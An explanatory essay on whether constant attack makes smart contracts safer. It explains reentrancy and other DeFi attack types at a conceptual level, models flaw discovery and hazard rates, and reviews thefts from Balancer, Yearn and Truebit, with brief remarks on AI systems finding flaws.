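# Does constant attack make software safer? Evidence from smart contracts and its relevance to AI

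## Smart contracts and who attacks them

A smart contract is a computer program that holds money and pays it out by its own rules. It runs on a blockchain, a record of accounts and payments that many independent computers maintain together, so no bank or company has to approve what the program does. The computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term in 1994, according to the Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts*. He compared a smart contract to a vending machine, which releases a snack when the right coins go in, without a shopkeeper having to agree to the sale. People now use smart contracts to lend, borrow and trade very large sums. Few other kinds of software have held so much money in the open for so long. Anyone can inspect the programs and try to empty them, and thieves have been trying for about ten years.

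### Blockchains, contracts and protocols

A blockchain is a ledger kept by a network of computers, with no central record-keeper. *Auditing Smart Contracts*, a study of the market for security reviews (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025), describes how the computers group transactions into blocks, agree on each block by a fixed procedure, and tie it cryptographically to the block before. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, was built for payments in its own currency. Ethereum, the leading blockchain for smart contracts, also stores programs, and it adds a new block about every 12 seconds. Its currency is ether.

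A smart contract on Ethereum is an account controlled by code instead of a person. Like a person's account, it has an address and a balance. When somebody sends a transaction to that address, the computers on the network run the code, arrive at the same result and update their copies of the shared record. The code can change the contract's stored data, send money, or call other contracts, which then run their own code.

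A useful financial service often needs several contracts working together. Such a set is called a protocol, and Landsman and colleagues say it can contain anything from one contract to thousands. Fortune gives the example of MakerDAO, a lending protocol. A user locks up some ether as collateral, and the contract lets the user create a certain amount of another currency, Dai, without a loan officer reviewing the application. Services like this are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. The money that users have deposited in a protocol is its value locked, which Landsman and colleagues compare to a bank's total deposits. Unlike a bank robber, however, somebody who finds the right flaw in a protocol can sometimes take the deposits, so value locked is also a rough measure of how much an attacker could steal.

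Public blockchains like Ethereum are permissionless, meaning anyone can use, build on or attack them without an operator's approval. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* for developers explains that anyone who can write the code and pay the network's fee can launch a contract. That contract can also call contracts that strangers wrote. Some of the code comes from people Landsman and colleagues call "adventurous enthusiasts, and ambitious amateurs". A fully permissionless protocol cannot turn away a suspicious user, as a bank can by closing the customer's account.

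### Why a theft is hard to undo

Undoing a payment once it is in the chain requires persuading most of the network to adopt a different version of history, so victims of theft today can't count on it. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure in Cryptocurrencies*, a review of how projects handled serious flaws up to 2020, describes a well-known case in which Ethereum's participants reversed a theft of about $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. A minority disagreed and kept the old history as a separate currency.

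The programs can be as hard to change as the payments. Nobody can alter an immutable contract, including the developers who wrote it. This appeals to depositors, who need not worry that the developers will rewrite the terms, but it also means that nobody can fix a mistake. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that a piece of cryptography in Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where coins came from, was no longer safe. The contracts held about $491 million and nobody could patch them, so the foundation told users to withdraw their money over the following weeks.

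Many protocols avoid this problem by having a fixed contract forward every request to a second contract, which the developers can replace. Whoever holds the upgrade key, a secret credential for changing or pausing the protocol, can then repair a flaw. But depositors again have to trust the key holder, and thieves can try to steal the key.

### Public code and readable code

The code of a smart contract has to be public, because the computers on the network must run it to check the result. Programmers write most contracts in a language called Solidity. *Security Considerations*, part of the Solidity manual, warns that even data labelled "private" is visible to everyone.

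Although anyone can see a contract's code on the blockchain, it is hard to read. Programmers write source code, with names and comments that a person can follow. A program called a compiler turns this into bytecode, a long string of machine instructions, and only the bytecode goes on the blockchain. The translation loses information, and Sourcify's *What is source code verification?* notes that nobody can reverse it to recover the original source. A specialist can still work out a good deal from the bytecode alone, but the work is slow.

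Developers who want to be trusted therefore publish their source as well. A checking service such as Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum, compiles the published source and compares the result with the bytecode at the contract's address. If the two match, the contract gets the label "verified". The word misleads newcomers, because it means only that the published source is the source of the running program, which may still be full of mistakes. *Verifying smart contracts*, another of the Ethereum project's guides, distinguishes this check from formal verification, which is a computer-checked proof that a program meets a written specification.

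In July 2017 an attacker noticed that the bytecode of certain wallets made by the company Parity lacked an access check that was in the published source, and took about $30 million from three accounts. Reviewers had read the source, which differed from the deployed bytecode.

Some developers do not publish their source code, partly to deter thieves. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025), in *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, found that about 15% of the 50,000 most active contracts on Ethereum had unpublished source. They then examined 6,554 automated trading contracts with unpublished source. Their tool flagged 1,046 as vulnerable and produced working thefts against 394 of them on a private copy of the blockchain. They also found 104 real attacks on such contracts, with losses of about $2.76 million, so hiding the source does not keep thieves out. These figures do not show whether the same contracts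 would have lost more if their source had been public. Publishing source remains the established practice, though Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, worry that readable source now also helps AI systems that search for flaws in bulk.

### A contract that pays too early

The most famous flaw in smart contracts is simple enough to work through with small numbers. Suppose a contract acts as a shared piggy bank. It holds 100 coins, of which 99 belong to various depositors and 1 belongs to an attacker, and it keeps a record of what it owes each of them. When a depositor asks for a withdrawal, the contract does three things in this order:

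1. It looks up the depositor's balance in its records.
2. It sends that many coins.
3. It sets the recorded balance to zero.

This is harmless when the depositor is an ordinary user. But a depositor may be another smart contract, and on Ethereum sending coins to a contract can run that contract's code. The attacker's code asks for another withdrawal when a coin arrives. The piggy bank is still on step 2 and has not reached step 3, so its records still show a balance of 1. It pays again, which triggers another request, and so on.

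| Moment | Coins left in the contract | Attacker's recorded balance | Coins in the attacker's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| After the first payment | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second payment | 98 | 1 | 2 |
| After the hundredth payment | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| After step 3 finally runs | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The attacker put in 1 coin and took out 100. The contract's records still show that it owes 99 coins to everyone else, but it has none left. The whole attack can happen in a single transaction, so no one can stop it partway through.

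Swapping the last two steps fixes this. If the contract sets the balance to zero before it sends anything, the balance is already zero when the second request arrives, so the contract pays nothing more and the attacker gets back only the original coin.

Programmers call this flaw reentrancy, because the attacker's code re-enters the contract before the contract has finished. The attacker doesn't need to guess a password or forge a signature. Every instruction runs as written, but the programmer did not foresee that somebody would use the contract this way. The Solidity manual warns that checking for unforeseen uses is much harder than checking that a program does its ordinary job. The 2016 theft from The DAO exploited a reentrancy flaw, and such attacks still happen. *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks*, an entry in the software-security organisation OWASP's list of the ten leading risks to smart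 contracts, cites the trading protocol GMX, which lost $42 million to a more elaborate version in July 2025.

### Other ways in

Attackers also steal a lot of money without exploiting a bug in a single contract. One way is through the price feed, or oracle. A contract cannot look up outside information such as market prices, so it relies on an oracle to bring that information onto the blockchain. A lending contract that receives a false price will lend real money against nearly worthless collateral. The protocol Hydration lost $2.23 million this way when a forged price update made a small amount of collateral look as if it were worth billions (White, *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*).

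A bridge moves tokens between blockchains, typically by locking them on one chain and issuing counterparts on the other. If somebody can create counterparts without locking anything, they can exchange them for the locked tokens. White reports in *Cyber bridge exploited for almost $1 million* that an attacker apparently did this to the network Cyber, creating tokens on Solana and unlocking about 5.21 million on Ethereum, worth roughly $990,000. Bridges can hold far more than that. In August 2021 a hacker took more than $600 million from PolyNetwork, a platform for moving assets between chains, and later returned most of it.

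A private key is the secret number that authorises payments from an account, so anyone who obtains a copy can spend the account's money. Careful projects therefore split the authority, for instance by requiring signatures from four of seven keyholders, but even an elaborate split can fail. Chainflip, a protocol for swapping coins between blockchains, divided its key among 150 participants, required 100 of them to sign, and changed the key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that somebody still took $12 million in a transaction that carried the protocol's own signature.

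Attackers can also trick staff with access into installing malicious software or approving a payment. Ordinary users can be tricked in the same way, because the raw transactions they approve are nearly unreadable. The largest theft so far may have begun with a member of staff. On 30 October 2026, Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, announced that suspected hackers had taken about $6.3 billion. *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) reported that Binance's initial findings pointed to a software engineer's laptop as the possible way in. *Gone in 20 minutes* (Reuters, 2026) confirmed the sum and that it was a record.

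Binance is a company with employees and internal systems, not a smart contract. Thefts from such companies are evidence about how well they protect those systems, but have little bearing on whether publicly exposed code gets safer. Headline totals for "crypto hacks" often combine thefts from companies with thefts from smart contracts.

### Who takes part, and who pays

Developers write the contracts, and depositors put money into them. Auditors review code for a fee, usually before launch. White hats look for flaws to report, and some do it for a bug bounty, which is a standing offer of payment.

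Reporting a flaw can be difficult because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a contract's owners may be pseudonymous and offer no channel for reports. Yang and colleagues had to send their warnings through a messaging service for blockchain addresses. During the Parity theft of 2017, when another $150 million could still be stolen, a group of volunteers moved exposed funds into their own custody to return them safely. It is unclear whether this was legal.

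Thieves range from individuals to governments. The blockchain shows everyone which account received the stolen money, but not who controls it, so protocols often bargain with an anonymous thief. Hydration and Chainflip each offered the attacker 10% for the return of the rest. It can also be hard to tell a thief from a white hat. The PolyNetwork hacker claimed to have been exposing the flaw all along. State-backed groups are more formidable opponents. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, attributes the Binance theft with "high confidence" to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit. The FBI had blamed the same group for the theft of $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

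When a protocol loses money, its depositors bear most of the immediate loss. Landsman and colleagues, who compiled a database of over 300 breaches, put the average loss at more than $20 million and describe recovery as rare. The protocol's treasury, which holds money from developers and investors, sometimes loses money too, either directly or because the protocol compensates its users. But those who made the mistake often do not bear most of the loss, which ought to temper optimism about learning from attacks.

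Smart contracts are also useful to study because a flaw in one can lead directly to the money, which lets researchers state its seriousness in dollars. With most software, estimating the harm a flaw could do takes a good deal of guesswork. The AI company Anthropic chose smart contracts for measuring how well AI systems exploit flaws for this reason. Being able to measure the harm also makes the past decade of thefts unusually informative about whether systems that their builders left open to attack became safer. AI developers also release systems that strangers immediately try to break, so the thefts may help answer whether the same would hold for powerful AI.

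## The claim that constant attack makes systems safer

Many people who build on public blockchains think that constant attack makes their systems safer. They argue that attackers find the flaws, developers fix them, and the result is stronger than a system shielded from attack. Parts of this argument are much older than blockchains, and some parts have better support than others.

### Where the claim comes from

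Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how their cipher works, so only the key has to stay secret. This rule, called Kerckhoffs's principle, tells designers not to depend on a secret design, but it does not promise that publishing a design will improve it. Eric Raymond, a programmer who championed open-source software, went further and argued that if enough people read a program, every bug will be easy for somebody to spot. The security engineer Ross Anderson discussed both ideas in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), along with the objection that hackers can read the code too.

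The best-known version of this claim for blockchains comes from *Bubble Boy and the Sewer Rat*, a talk that the Bitcoin advocate Andreas Antonopoulos gave in October 2015 (transcribed by WeUseCoins). Banks were then planning private blockchains, which only a few approved institutions could use. Antonopoulos compared these to a child raised in a sterile bubble. He argued that an isolated system has bugs like any other, but its owners don't find out about them. He said Bitcoin was more like a swarm of sewer rats because it had developed immunity over six years of attacks.

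A member of the audience asked why a bank could not take good open-source code and run it privately. Antonopoulos answered that "when the pressure goes away, so do the standards," and gave the example of Apache, a widely used web server. If a bank runs Apache on an internal network, he said, it falls behind on updates and strangers no longer test its copy.

In *Gaming the Future*, an updated version of a book written with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, Allison Duettmann (2024) argues that constant attack makes cryptocurrency software safer as a whole by eliminating insecure programs. Thieves make the environment so hostile that insecure software "dies quickly", and the more secure programs remain. Duettmann hopes that software tested in this way will eventually outcompete the insecure systems that most of the world runs on.

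### Four kinds of exposure, and two ways to improve

A system can have public code, public access, real stakes or invited testing without the others, though these arguments tend to treat them as one thing. The bank's private copy of Apache has public code, but strangers cannot reach it. Anyone could call the trading contracts that Yang and colleagues studied, but the contracts' owners had not published the source code. Bitcoin had public code and public access in its first two years, but hardly anybody thought it was worth attacking. A developer can invite testers to search a contract for flaws before it holds any money.

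So evidence for one kind of exposure may not carry over to another. Finding serious flaws through a bug bounty is a good reason to pay for bug bounties, but a much weaker reason to leave $100 million where thieves can reach it.

A second confusion is between improving one system and removing the weakest systems from a population. Bitcoin's developers repaired Bitcoin, so the same system got better. Suppose instead that developers launch a hundred contracts and thieves empty the twenty least secure. The remaining eighty are safer on average than the original hundred, although nobody has changed their code. That may help someone choosing where to deposit money next year, but it doesn't help the depositors in the twenty, and it won't make next year's new contracts safer unless their developers copy the remaining eighty.

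### Six premises

For constant attack to make systems safer, several things have to be true. Stated separately, they are:

1. Attacks reveal flaws. Somebody besides the attacker has to learn what went wrong. Theft from a smart contract is hard to hide, because the blockchain records it, but other attacks can stay secret for years. Antonopoulos gave the example of the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who hid the fact that they had broken the German Enigma cipher because the Germans would otherwise have improved it.

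2. Developers repair revealed flaws before those flaws do more harm. In one case that Antonopoulos described, the creator of a currency called 42-coin had promised that only 42 coins would ever exist, but left out the two lines of code that would have enforced the limit. Several people noticed and wrote to the developer, who had abandoned the project. By the time of the talk there were 48 coins.

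3. Repairs and new features add fewer flaws than developers remove. Anderson expects newly added code to account for most of the unreliability of a mature program. A project that adds features quickly enough can cancel out everything it gains from fixing bugs.

4. Each loss is bearable. Children build immunity from the infections they survive. A reentrancy attack can empty a contract in a single transaction, and then there may be nothing left to make stronger.

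5. Lessons reach other systems. Antonopoulos complained that this often fails. Bitcoin's rivals shared its problem with malleability, which lets a stranger alter a payment's identifying number, and their developers were not fixing it. A published lesson also reaches thieves, who can go looking for the same mistake elsewhere.

6. Later attackers are no abler than earlier ones. For about twenty years, according to Anderson, few outsiders paid attention to the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. AI systems that find old flaws cheaply could bring about a similar change for smart contracts.

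Developers can learn from attacks on their own system even if nobody else does, so this kind of learning doesn't require premise 5. Weeding can work even when nobody repairs anything, but it depends heavily on premise 5, because new developers have to find out which designs survived and reuse them.

### A simple model of attack and repair

Some arithmetic helps to show what attack can and cannot do. Suppose that a system has N hidden flaws, and that people find each of them at a rate r per year. If r is 0.5, a flaw stays hidden for two years on average. Developers fix a flaw as soon as anyone finds it, but their changes to the code also introduce a new flaws per year. The number of hidden flaws then changes at the rate

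dN/dt = a − rN

When there are many flaws, people find them faster than developers add them, so N falls. It stops falling at N = a/r, where the two rates are equal. From then on, people find rN = a flaws a year, and every flaw developers add is eventually found.

Who finds it matters a great deal. Say that friends (the developers, auditors and white hats) find a share w of the flaws first and do no harm with them. Thieves find the rest, so in the steady state

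thefts per year = (1 − w) × a

The rate of discovery, r, has dropped out. Here are two systems whose developers each add six flaws a year, and whose friends find two thirds of them first:

| | Slow discovery | Fast discovery |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws per year (a) | 6 | 6 |
| Rate at which people find each flaw (r) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Hidden flaws in the steady state (a/r) | 12 | 3 |
| Flaws found per year | 6 | 6 |
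| Thefts per year | 2 | 2 |

The system with fast discovery has fewer hidden flaws, 3 instead of 12, but thieves rob it just as often. To reduce thefts, its developers have to introduce fewer new flaws or get friends to find a larger share of them. They could also stop changing the code except to make repairs. If the repairs add no new flaws, a is zero and thefts eventually stop. This is probably the most favourable case for the claim.

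Early discovery of a flaw can still save a lot of money if deposits start small and grow. Suppose a contract opens with no deposits and gains $10 million a year. It has one flaw from the start, which a thief will eventually find and use to take everything. If the thief takes two years on average to find it, the expected loss is $20 million, compared with $5 million if the average is six months.

Fast discovery saves a much smaller share of the loss when a flaw arrives late, because a contract's earlier survival does little to protect it from a new flaw. Suppose the contract above has reached $50 million after five years without a theft, and then an upgrade adds a flaw. The expected loss is $70 million with slow discovery and $55 million with fast discovery. The saving is still $15 million, but that is now about a fifth of the loss instead of three quarters.

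This benefit also depends on thieves striking as soon as they can. Another audience member argued to Antonopoulos that someone with an effective attack on Bitcoin would do better to wait until it could earn millions. Antonopoulos called this a good point and agreed that nobody had yet attacked Bitcoin in every possible way. He added that Bitcoin had a "honeymoon period" of more than two years, when it had some horrific bugs, including one that allowed the creation of billions of coins. Its developers had time to fix the worst of them because so few people cared to attack it.

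On this account, Bitcoin got through its weakest years because people friendly to the project found its flaws before serious attackers took an interest. That corresponds to a high w in the model. It fits poorly with the sewer rat comparison, and seems to support a sheltered start more than constant attack. Antonopoulos also said that newer currencies no longer get such a grace period.

### What the model leaves out

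The result that r makes no difference holds only if w stays the same as discovery speeds up, which it often won't. If friends find each flaw at a rate f and thieves at a rate h, then r is f + h, w is f/(f + h), and there are a × h/(f + h) thefts per year. With six new flaws a year and equal rates for friends and thieves, there are three thefts a year. If the thieves triple their effort and the friends do not, there are four and a half. Openness therefore leads to more thefts when the exposure attracts only thieves, even though flaws are removed faster, and to fewer when it attracts mostly friends.

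Exposure may also affect a, the number of new flaws, which the model treats as fixed. Anderson suggests that programmers take more care when they know that others will read and comment on their code. If fear of thieves has the same effect, attack could reduce a. This seems to be one of the more promising ways the claim could be true, but the model can't test it.

Most of the model's other simplifications make the claim look stronger. Developers in the model repair every flaw immediately, whereas Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems only the eighth time somebody reported them. Flaws in the model are also independent, but in practice a new kind of attack can expose many at once. Reaching the steady state also takes time. When discovery is slow, any excess of flaws takes about 1.4 years to halve, so a young protocol may still have excess flaws from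 its launch.

### Does openness favour attack or defence?

The model also treats all flaws as equally hard to find, which is clearly wrong. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) allows for flaws of very different difficulty and reaches a related conclusion. Testers find the obvious bugs first, so the remaining ones get harder to trigger. Under standard assumptions about software reliability, the chance of a failure after t hours of testing is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing therefore makes failures about ten times rarer but never eliminates them.

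Suppose that the developers hide the source code, and that this makes every bug five times harder to find. This slows down an attacker, but it also slowed down the testers, who removed fewer bugs before the attacker came along. The two effects cancel, so a product that needed 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures still needs 10,000 hours. Opening the code again would help attackers and defenders equally.

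Anderson said that this holds only in an ideal world, where bugs are numerous and independent, testers find them at random, and developers fix them immediately. He likened it to a theorem in economics that every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue. Governments that sold mobile-phone licences under slightly different rules raised very different sums, because real auctions are not well behaved. Such a theorem is useful for showing where to look for differences between the real world and the ideal one.

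One advantage attackers have is that they need to find only one bug. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. Because there are so many, an attacker can expect to find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who puts in a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, and so has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of having fixed the one the attacker found. The defender has found nearly all the bugs that anyone has ever found, but that is not enough if the system cannot bear a single loss (premise 4).

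Anderson wrote that hostile testers are much more effective, and that evaluators paid by the vendor are often "nowhere near as good" as the people who attack a product after its release. Real attackers therefore probably reveal flaws that invited testers miss, which gives the claim some support. The value of finding those flaws depends on how much the attackers steal in the process.

### Evidence from ordinary software

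Researchers were trying to measure whether finding flaws depletes the supply well before smart contracts existed. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla used a public database of security flaws to follow four operating systems after their release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If the supply were running out, new reports should have fallen as each system aged, but Rescorla found no clear decline in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999. Pooling all the data gave undiscovered flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, though he knew this method exaggerated the effect. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

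Rescorla then asked whether publishing a flaw does any good. Publication tells every attacker about it, and many users are slow to install the fix. The alternative is to keep quiet and hope that no attacker finds it independently. Suppose that publication leads to 100 units of harm, and that an attacker who found the flaw first would do another 20 units in secret before it became public. Publishing then does less harm only if the chance of rediscovery is above 100/120, or 83%. If the supply of flaws is huge and people find them in random order, the chance that two people find the same one is far lower than that.

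This argument is weaker for smart contracts. Each Windows user has to update their own copy, but everyone who uses a lending protocol calls the same contract. If its developers can replace the code, they can protect all of their users at once, sometimes before the flaw becomes public. Rescorla allowed that fixing flaws without disclosing them might change the balance of harms and benefits. But other protocols may have copied the code, and his worry about publication applies fully to them.

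Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter suspected that the database had misled Rescorla, partly because it did not reliably record when each flaw entered the software. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), they studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD failed to improve, less careful projects presumably would not either. For each of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, they searched old versions of the source code by hand to find when it first appeared.

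Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already there when the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. A reliability model that fitted the data estimated one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also implied that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws after seven and a half years. But half of the old flaws that people found had taken at least 2.6 years to find.

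This improvement is hard to attribute to attackers. OpenBSD's developers had searched their own code extensively before the study began, and they kept looking. Ozment and Schechter counted vulnerability reports, not break-ins, and had no measure of how hard people were searching, so some of the decline could reflect waning interest. Windows NT almost certainly drew more attackers than OpenBSD, yet Rescorla saw no clear improvement in it. The two studies used data of such different quality that the comparison proves little, but it fits the idea that careful searching by developers matters more than the number of attackers.

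A longer study found the same gradual improvement in old code, but not in new code. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (2022), followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 (263 flaws) and the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020 (1,630 flaws). The number of known flaws per line of code generally fell in both, though the most recent releases may look better than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws. Among newly added lines, the density of flaws varied from release to release with no reliable improvement, and Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. This weakens premise 3, because two decades of finding and fixing flaws in OpenBSD had not reliably taught its developers to make fewer of them.

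## Whether surviving attack shows that code is safe

Depositors cannot count the flaws left in a protocol, so many judge its safety by its age. Builders call code "battle-tested" when it has held a lot of money for years without a theft. The strength of that evidence depends on who tried to break in during those years and how hard they tried.

### The hazard rate and the Lindy effect

The hazard rate of a protocol that has not yet been exploited is the chance that thieves will exploit it in the next month. If 1,000 unexploited protocols are running at the start of a month and thieves exploit ten of them by the end, the group's hazard rate for that month is 1%.

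The idea that this rate falls with age is an instance of the Lindy effect, which the essayist Nassim Taleb described in *Antifragile*. The longer a technology has lasted, on this view, the longer it is likely to last. Taleb gave few mathematical details. Cook supplied some in a blog post, starting from the assumption that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which most things die young and a few last a very long time. Let t be age, in units of the shortest possible lifetime, and let c be a positive constant. The share of the original group that outlasts t is 1/t^c, and the group is dying off at a rate of c/t^(c+1). Dividing the death rate by the surviving share gives

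hazard rate at age t = c/t

A four-year-old protocol would then have an eighth of the hazard rate of a six-month-old one. If c is more than 1, something that has lasted k years has an expected remaining life of k/(c − 1) years, which equals its age when c is 2. By contrast, an atom's hazard rate never changes, and a person's rises with age.

Cook warns that the formula is for someone who knows only how long a thing has lasted. Anyone who also has evidence that it is in decline must take that into account. There is usually much more to know about a smart contract, such as when its developers last changed it and whether anyone still maintains it.

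### A falling rate without any improvement

Suppose that 1,000 protocols launch on the same day and their code never changes. Each month, thieves have a 10% chance of exploiting each of the 100 weak protocols and a 0.1% chance of exploiting each of the 900 strong ones. In the first month they exploit about 11 protocols, a rate of 1.1%. After two years, about 8 weak protocols and 879 strong ones remain, and the monthly rate has fallen by more than four fifths, to 0.19%. Yet each surviving protocol is as easy to exploit as it was at launch. A depositor who picks a survivor at random has less than a 1% chance of picking a weak one, compared with 10% at launch.

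This kind of sorting can produce the Lindy formula. If each protocol has its own constant hazard rate, and those rates vary across the group according to a gamma distribution (a common lopsided curve), the group's hazard rate at age t is c/(b + t), where b and c describe the spread. This is close to c/t when t is large. A hazard rate that falls as Taleb and Cook would expect therefore does not prove that any protocol improved.

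Many protocols do not survive a theft. DL News' *Hacks kill most DeFi projects* reported on 64 projects that held at least $1 million when they were robbed, and only 25 (39%) survived. The figures come from Cozy Finance, which offers insurance-like cover to such projects. Projects that reimbursed their users were much more likely to survive, so survival depends partly on wealth. A carelessly built protocol with a large treasury may outlast a more carefully built one that cannot afford to repay its users.

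### Counting only the protocols still at risk

Many protocols escape theft because they no longer hold anything to steal, and counting them as survivors makes old code look safer than it is. In another invented group of 1,000 protocols, thieves exploit 80 in the first 6 months and 20 in the next 42. The early rate is 80/(1,000 × 6), or about 1.3% a month. The later rate depends on how many protocols still hold money.

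| | Counting every protocol not yet exploited | Counting only those that still hold money |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols at risk after month 6 | 920 | 120 |
| Exploits in months 7 to 48 | 20 | 20 |
| Monthly hazard rate | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Fall from the early rate of 1.3% | 26-fold | About threefold |

The thefts are the same in both columns, but the correction removes most of the apparent gain in safety. It can also increase the gain. If only 400 of the 1,000 protocols ever attracted deposits, the early rate was 3.3%, and the fall is about eightfold. Landsman and colleagues found that nearly 80% of hacks come within six months of launch, but this doesn't settle how much the risk falls, because it is a share of hacks and not a hazard rate.

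To settle the question, researchers would need data on every protocol, including those that thieves never robbed. The data would have to include each protocol's launch date, the date of every code change, monthly deposits, and the date and cause of any theft. Researchers could then use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to allow for patients who leave a trial early. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of how long thieves take to exploit a protocol.

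Public data are poorly suited to testing whether surviving attack shows that code is safe. The design of *ASRI* (2026), an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets, called for each protocol's age and history of exploits, but the working version uses neither. Its source database, DefiLlama, supplies audit counts through its interface but no launch dates. Bundi (2026), in *Pricing the DeFi Tail*, merged seven public lists into a dataset of 1,075 losses since 2020, worth $9.45 billion, but no protocol had suffered enough losses for Bundi to estimate its risk separately. Bundi instead estimated a rate for each sector, such as lending, and divided it among protocols by value locked, so a new protocol and an old one of the same size in the same sector are assigned the same risk. Better records would help with comparisons between groups, but it would still be hard to show that a particular protocol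 had become safer.

### Balancer and Yearn

Balancer is an exchange where people trade against shared pools of deposits. On 3 November 2025, thieves emptied pools in its second version, Balancer V2, through a flaw that had been in the code for about four years. The contracts rounded certain amounts in the wrong direction. The resulting errors were tiny in ordinary trading but became large enough to exploit under unusual conditions. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, including thefts from projects that had copied the code, with about $45 million reportedly recovered.

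Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, traced the flaw to new kinds of pool that Balancer's developers added between July and September 2021. An early comment in the code had noted that the rounding caused no error unless somebody overrode a particular function, which the new pools did.

Four audit firms had reviewed parts of Balancer V2. OpenZeppelin's reviews did not cover the new pools. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that Trail of Bits found the same problem in a related type of pool in October 2021, but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it and marked its severity as "undetermined". In September 2022 the firm examined the pools that thieves later robbed, but that review did not cover the mathematics library that contained the problem. Both firms have reputations to protect in their accounts of these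 reviews, though the dates of the code changes are public.

Trail of Bits also says that in 2021 the industry did not see rounding errors as a major danger. The biggest thefts that year involved stolen keys, missing access checks and hacked websites. Rounding attacks became more common in 2023 and 2024, when thieves drained the protocol Hundred Finance and then used the same flaw against others, including Sonne Finance. Few thieves seem to have been looking for such flaws during Balancer's first two years, so its survival in that period is weak evidence that its code was free of this flaw.

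The Lindy claim is that old code has a low hazard rate, not a zero one, so one theft from an old protocol does not refute it. It is more useful to ask what Balancer's record was evidence of, and the same question applies to Yearn, a well-known service that invests users' deposits in other protocols. On 30 November 2025 a thief took about $9 million from yETH, a Yearn product that bundled several tokens backed by ether. The Defiant's *Yearn Finance Suffers $9 Million Exploit* reported that Yearn blamed a numerical bug and a wider design problem, and that helpers recovered about $2.4 million. It was the third theft from a Yearn product since 2021.

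Yearn's main vaults, with over $570 million in deposits, did not use the faulty code and lost nothing. For the same reason, their good record was no evidence about yETH's safety. Rekt's *Yearn*, an account on an anonymous site that chronicles such thefts, describes yETH as a separate product that used unusual mathematics and that Yearn had more or less stopped maintaining.

ChainSecurity had audited the yETH contracts. Its *Yearn yETH Smart Contracts Security Audit* reported "a high level of security" and no critical or high-severity issues, though it urged Yearn to extend its tests significantly and warned that a time-limited review cannot find everything. The full report, *Code Assessment of the Yearn yETH Smart Contracts* (2023), came out 29 months before the theft.

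Sixteen days after the yETH theft, somebody took another $300,000 from an outdated Yearn contract. According to BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2025), the thief used a misconfiguration that people had identified in 2023. The contract had therefore survived for about two years with a known flaw.

### Truebit and unpublished code

In January 2026 a thief made about $26 million from a contract that sold TRU, the Truebit project's token. *Explained*, an analysis by the security firm Halborn, attributes the theft to an arithmetic flaw that let the thief obtain TRU for almost nothing and sell it back. The contract was about five years old, and its developers had not published the source code.

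Outsiders could study the contract only by working through its bytecode, so its five years without a theft might mean that it was hard to break or that hardly anyone had tried. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counts Truebit among four thefts from contracts with unverified source. Four cases cannot show whether hidden code is more dangerous, because nobody knows how much money sat in similar contracts that thieves left alone. Yang and colleagues found that unpublished source is common even among Ethereum's most active contracts, so some thefts from such contracts would occur even if hiding the code made no difference.

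Hiding the source may well delay a theft, but it probably slows white hats more than thieves. A thief who hopes for $26 million has reason to spend months on the bytecode, while a white hat can expect a far smaller reward, and perhaps none. If white hats are slowed more, thieves will find a larger share of the flaws first, and a long period without a theft will be weaker evidence of safety when the source is hidden than when it is published.

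Truebit's developers could have fixed the code during those five years, because the contracts were upgradeable. Cantina's *The Truebit Exploit Explained* argues that the developers missed repeated chances to have the code reviewed again, and that keeping source code unpublished gives less protection now that AI has made bytecode easier to analyse.

### Years of use and months of searching

A contract's survival is evidence of safety only to the extent that capable people have tried to break in and failed. Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and a month of skilled searching would find such a flaw half the time. After three such months without a discovery, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 11%, whereas after three years in which nobody looked it would still be 50%.

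Many flawed contracts seem to survive because they are not worth robbing. *All Your Tokens are Belong to Us* (2024) examined 348 contracts that failed to check addresses properly. Thieves had exploited only 3 of them, although another 47 were at risk. The study suggests that thieves had little reason to attack the contracts that stayed in use because their balances were low. *Mining Characteristics of Vulnerable Smart Contracts Across Lifecycle Stages* (2025) found that, for most types of flaw, about 10% of the affected contracts had more than 1,400 days between their first and last transactions.

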